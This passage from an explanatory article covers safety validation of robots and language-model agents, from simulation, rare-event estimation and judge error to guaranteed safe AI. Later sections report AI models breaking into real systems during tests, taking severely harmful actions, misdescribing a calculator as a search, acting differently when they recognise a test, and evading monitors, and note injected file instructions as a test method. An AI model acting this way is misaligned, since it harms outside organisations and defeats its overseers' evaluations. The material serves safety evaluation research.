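Real trials are the most direct test of a simulator, but they are slow, so engineers try to get more from each one by pairing it with a simulated run of the same situation. The average difference between the two shows how far the simulator is off, and the engineer can use it to correct a much larger set of simulations:

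estimate = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a simulated robot arm succeeds in 90% of 1,000 scenes. In 50 of these scenes, the simulated arm succeeds in 86% and the real arm succeeds in 74%. The correction is 74 − 86 = −12 points, so the estimate for the real arm is 90 − 12 = 78%.

How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the simulated results an adjustable weight, a technique called control variates. With n pairs, k further simulations and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

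(1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × (variance of one real result) / n

Even unlimited simulation can't reduce the estimate's variance below (1 − ρ²) times the variance from the n real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Simulation can therefore make 100 real trials at most as informative as 133 if the correlation is 0.5, or 526 if it is 0.9. Luo and colleagues also raise the correlation by training a model on some of the pairs of real and simulated results to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scene. The engineer then can't use those pairs in the estimate.

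With a real robot arm, the gain was modest. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. To make each real trial and its simulated counterpart match more closely, they used the same random seed in both and averaged the simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Adding the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for the same interval width by over 25%.

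A more general policy had a correlation of 0.59 and saved over 20%. When Badithela and colleagues dropped its hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation gave no benefit. The policy nearly always did well from the other positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small remaining differences in performance. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate for a benchmark of delicate robot tasks.

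A poor simulator makes these intervals wider but not wrong, as long as the paired scenes are a random sample of all the scenes. The experiment met this condition only approximately, because the 700 extra objects came from an online library of 3D models instead of the real collection. Badithela and colleagues also warn that intervals from control variates can be too narrow, because they depend on a variance estimated from the same few pairs.

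Both studies estimate averages, which is easier than estimating rare failures. The braking robot would fail about once in 116 real trials, so 60 pairs would usually include no real failure, and the engineer couldn't measure how well the simulator predicts one. Comparing a continuous quantity, such as the shortest time to a collision, gives more information per trial. Luo and colleagues say validators still have to study rare outcomes and known kinds of failure separately.

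### The uncertainty is modelled too

A critic can object that all these methods replace one model with another. The tolerance calculation assumes that no new kind of reading appears, the confidence intervals assume independent readings, and a monitor checks only conditions that someone wrote down. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which each transition probability can lie anywhere in a set. The user must supply those sets, and the method treats the choice of probabilities in each state as independent of the choices in other states. If an engineer derives the sets from readings on clear days, the worst case that the method considers will not account for fog.

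The new assumptions are weaker and easier to test. The robot's misread rate at cell 2 is almost certainly not exactly 10%, but it is probably between 4.9% and 17.6%, and new readings could show that this range is wrong. A tolerance of 0.68 points doesn't assume any particular error rate, and a paired trial doesn't assume that the simulator is accurate.

This works well when the numbers in a model are wrong, but less well when the model leaves something out. No calculation with the braking robot's four inputs would reveal that a second robot sometimes pushes it from behind. An engineer can still compare the model's predictions with what happens, without knowing what might be missing. The model predicts that the robot will reach cell 1 in 14.5% of runs, so if it does so in 25 of the first 100, something is wrong. But this check would miss the fog, because the robot would still reach cell 1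 in 14.5% of runs. It would then go over the edge in 38% of those runs instead of 6%, so the accidents would be the first sign of the problem.

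## Applying the procedure to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task with software tools that let it run commands, edit files, read web pages and send messages. Suppose a company asks one to free up disk space on a server without damaging any customer records. Each of the four inputs to validation has a counterpart in this example.

| Input | Braking robot | Agent |
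|---|---|---|
| Policy | brake on "near" | the model, its instructions and the history of the task so far |
| Environment model | how the robot moves | how files, programs and remote services respond to a command |
| Sensor model | the chance of each reading in each cell | the text that tools return, such as a file listing cut off after 100 lines |
| Specification | never reach cell 0 | a program that compares the customer records before and after, or a second model that reads the run and judges it |

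The history is the policy's memory. A model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a distribution it computes, so the same history can lead to different commands. A validator can treat these random draws as disturbances, and can repeat a run exactly if the software lets the validator set the random seed and the tools return the same text. Changing the instructions or the model version creates a new policy, so the count of clean runs must restart.

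### Which methods still work

Ordinary simulation needs only a copy of the server that the agent can safely damage, and the usual bounds on the failure rate hold for tasks like those simulated. Failure search can use an adversary that changes the text the tools return, for example by hiding an instruction in a file, to look for changes that make the agent delete a record. Tree search and multilevel splitting also need to save and restore the environment's state, which is easy for a virtual machine but impossible for someone else's website.

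Reachability analysis and exact calculation lack a usable model of a language-model agent and its environment. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* illustrates the scale with GPT-2, a small language model whose vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token outputs. The replies from an agent's tools are just as varied, and strangers write some of them. An engineer can assume a maximum error in metres for a camera, but nobody knows how to state a similar bound for the contents of a web page.

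### Replaying real conversations

Even ordinary simulation needs realistic situations, and nobody can write down the distribution of everything that users ask. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking these situations from recent conversations. The company removes the older model's last reply from each conversation, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often a grader model finds a problem in the new reply.

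The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, assuming the previous model's rates worked almost as well as replay, which was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories. Where the rate changed by at least half, replay was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories.

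The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live service. They calculate that a perfect environment would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold.

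Agents make this harder because a run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, and repeating old commands on live systems could do damage. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' replies. When the simulator had access to the original run, the code repository and records of past tool calls, a second model could barely tell its runs from real ones. The second model picked the simulated run as the real one in 49.5% of comparisons, where 50% is chance, up from 11.6% when the simulator lacked that access. But if the simulator and the agent make the same wrong prediction about how a tool fails, the replay won't contain the actual failure.

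Outside auditors cannot access private conversations, but they can use the public ones in WildChat. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95% of forecasts based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Rarer failures still matter for a popular model, because at a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average.

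Wu and Hilton studied a very small version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They fed random text to models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the most likely next token. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

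Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produce the token, gave the best estimates. The alternative was to extrapolate from the model's internal activations. One such method splits the final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 samples into over four billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton still consider this approach promising because it doesn't require finding a failing input, which is sometimes practically impossible. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets, input search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero.

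In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study how risk grows with the number of requests. Each request has an elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest score among n requests rises roughly linearly with log n. To make a forecast, they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it.

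Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 0.1%. The logarithm of p has shrunk to three-quarters of its size, and the straight line means that it does so again with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
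| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used results from at most 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes far less computation than judging many sampled replies. The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, which stops being true when attackers learn which requests work.

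Work in 2026 has focused on randomness in the model's replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when it generated 10,000 random replies to each. To estimate the probability of a harmful reply, the researchers add a vector to the model's activations that makes refusals less likely, then correct for this change with importance weights. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

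The estimates also depended heavily on how a request was worded. For the model Phi-4, rephrasing one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict how often the model will reply harmfully when thousands of people make the same request in their own words.

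*Iterative Unalignment* trains the proposal by changing the model's weights. In the tests that were easiest to check, with events rarer than one in ten million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, including the training. The models were small, the outputs had at most 50 tokens, and the event was usually the appearance of a chosen token. An agent's run can have tens of thousands of tokens, and the importance weights would vary far more because they multiply at every token.

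In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate a safety-trained model's failure rate by extrapolating from a modified version that fails often. They compare the model before and after safety training to measure how the training changed the probability of each token. Then they apply that change in reverse, going past the original model until failures are common. From one batch of runs at that point, they estimate the failure rate and how fast it changes with the size of the reversal, and extend the trend back to the safety-trained model.

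The main example is a model trained to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. At 4.5 steps beyond the original model, 124 of 1,024 replies failed. The trained model is 5.5 steps back from that point. If, for instance, each step cut the failure rate to a fifth, the trained model would fail about 1.7 times in 100,000. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs the token probabilities of both models, and it assumes that the trend stays straight outside the measured range.

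Other methods need no proposal model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts computation to the unfinished replies that look most likely to fail. *SCARCE* (2026) applies subset simulation to a whole population of users, most of them harmless. Such methods may suit agents, since a validator can save a half-finished run in a virtual machine and continue it many times. This work does not yet include estimates for long runs with tools, and Angell and colleagues note that even a multi-turn conversation would require a model of how the user responds.

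### When the judge makes mistakes

All these methods estimate how often a judge flags a run, which may be very different from how often the agent fails. Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of runs, and the judge flags 90% of the failures but also 1% of the good runs. In 100,000 runs, the average result is:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Good runs | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

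Only 8% of the flagged runs are real failures, and the flagged rate is 11 times the true failure rate. With a failure rate of one in a million and the same judge, only about one flagged run in 11,000 would be real. Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's error, because its weights correct only for the proposal distribution.

If the judge's error rates are known, an engineer can correct the result:

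failure rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is correct. But if the engineer thinks the false-alarm rate is 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula gives 0.21%, about twice the true value. With an estimate of 1.1%, it gives a negative number. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 runs known to be good.

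People could read all 1,089 flagged runs and discard the false alarms, but that would leave ten missed failures among the 98,911 unflagged runs. At about one in 10,000, random checks would rarely find them. If a second judge had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, both would flag 81 real failures and only 10 good runs. But two language models reading the same text may well make the same mistakes.

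A program is usually a more reliable judge when it can check for the failure. Reichherzer and colleagues use a parser that recognises the insecure comparison in the code. In the server example, a program could compare the customer records exactly, but that check wouldn't detect that the agent had emailed them to somebody.

Replay can also look accurate despite judge errors, because OpenAI compares a grader's count before release with the same grader's count afterwards. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies, it misses half in both counts, and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

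### Agents that recognise a test

Suppose the braking robot can see the painted markings of a test track. When it sees them, it brakes on its second step regardless of the distance sensor's reading, as the repaired robot does. Otherwise it follows its original rule. It fails in 0.30% of runs on the track and 0.86% in the warehouse. The same fixed policy runs in both places but receives different observations, so the sensor model for the track is wrong for the warehouse. More trials on the track would only narrow the interval around 0.30%.

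For an agent, the markings of a test might be an invented company name or a task that resembles a published benchmark. If the agent acts differently when it finds such clues, neither a failure rate measured in tests nor the absence of failures in a search transfers to real use.

Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, the model answered yes for 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost 100% of traditional tests. The similar rates for real and replayed conversations are encouraging, but a model's answer to a direct question may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour.

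An agent can also mistake real use for a test, or at least describe it as one. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first accepted the models' written statements that they believed the targets were simulated. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran the most serious case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

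Anthropic then rebuilt that situation as a simulation. The model from the most serious case took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because that statement was correct, Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about real systems from the 30% figure.

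The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar problem, in which agents acted against real people and organisations during a test with internet access and some safety filters off. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 such cases. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, so these counts don't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

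In October, AISI published a further assessment, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It examines why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people's systems depend on.

The incidents also exposed a weakness in judges. Anthropic found that new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious case because the reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. A judge's detection rate therefore depends on the policy it is judging, and engineers have to remeasure it for each new model. Anthropic's earlier tests also never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and running those tests more often would not have filled that gap.

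### Guaranteed safe AI

Despite these difficulties, David Dalrymple and colleagues propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that advanced AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable behaviour, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. This is the procedure of the earlier sections, applied to much more general systems. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where possible it should include more outcomes than can actually occur.

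Nobody has a model of the environment for an agent that can use the internet, because it would have to cover other people and every service they run. A learned model might serve instead, but a model that predicts well isn't necessarily safe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that errors in memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions. The specification is just as difficult to write. A formula can forbid changes to a customer record, but there is no accepted formula for broader requirements such as "cause no harm".

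Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. For an agent, this can make a proof practical. Suppose the specification is that no data leaves a particular machine. The validator can assume that the agent might issue any command, and then prove only that the machine's permissions and connections never let data out, without analysing the language model.

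Such a proof still depends on its description of the machine. In the Anthropic incidents, the machine was described as having no internet connection, but it had one, so a proof based on that description would have been valid but useless. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, so the guarantee would have been valuable if something had also checked the connection while the agent ran. The approach also limits what the agent can do, since many useful tasks require sending data somewhere.

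More ambitiously, agents could learn world models that a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that this is feasible, citing learned models with measurable error and learning methods that improve a policy with a safety guarantee, but it presents the combination as a vision for future agents. The policies that current tools can verify in a closed loop are tiny compared with language models. For now, it is much more practical to prove properties of the permissions around a language-model agent's model than of the model itself.
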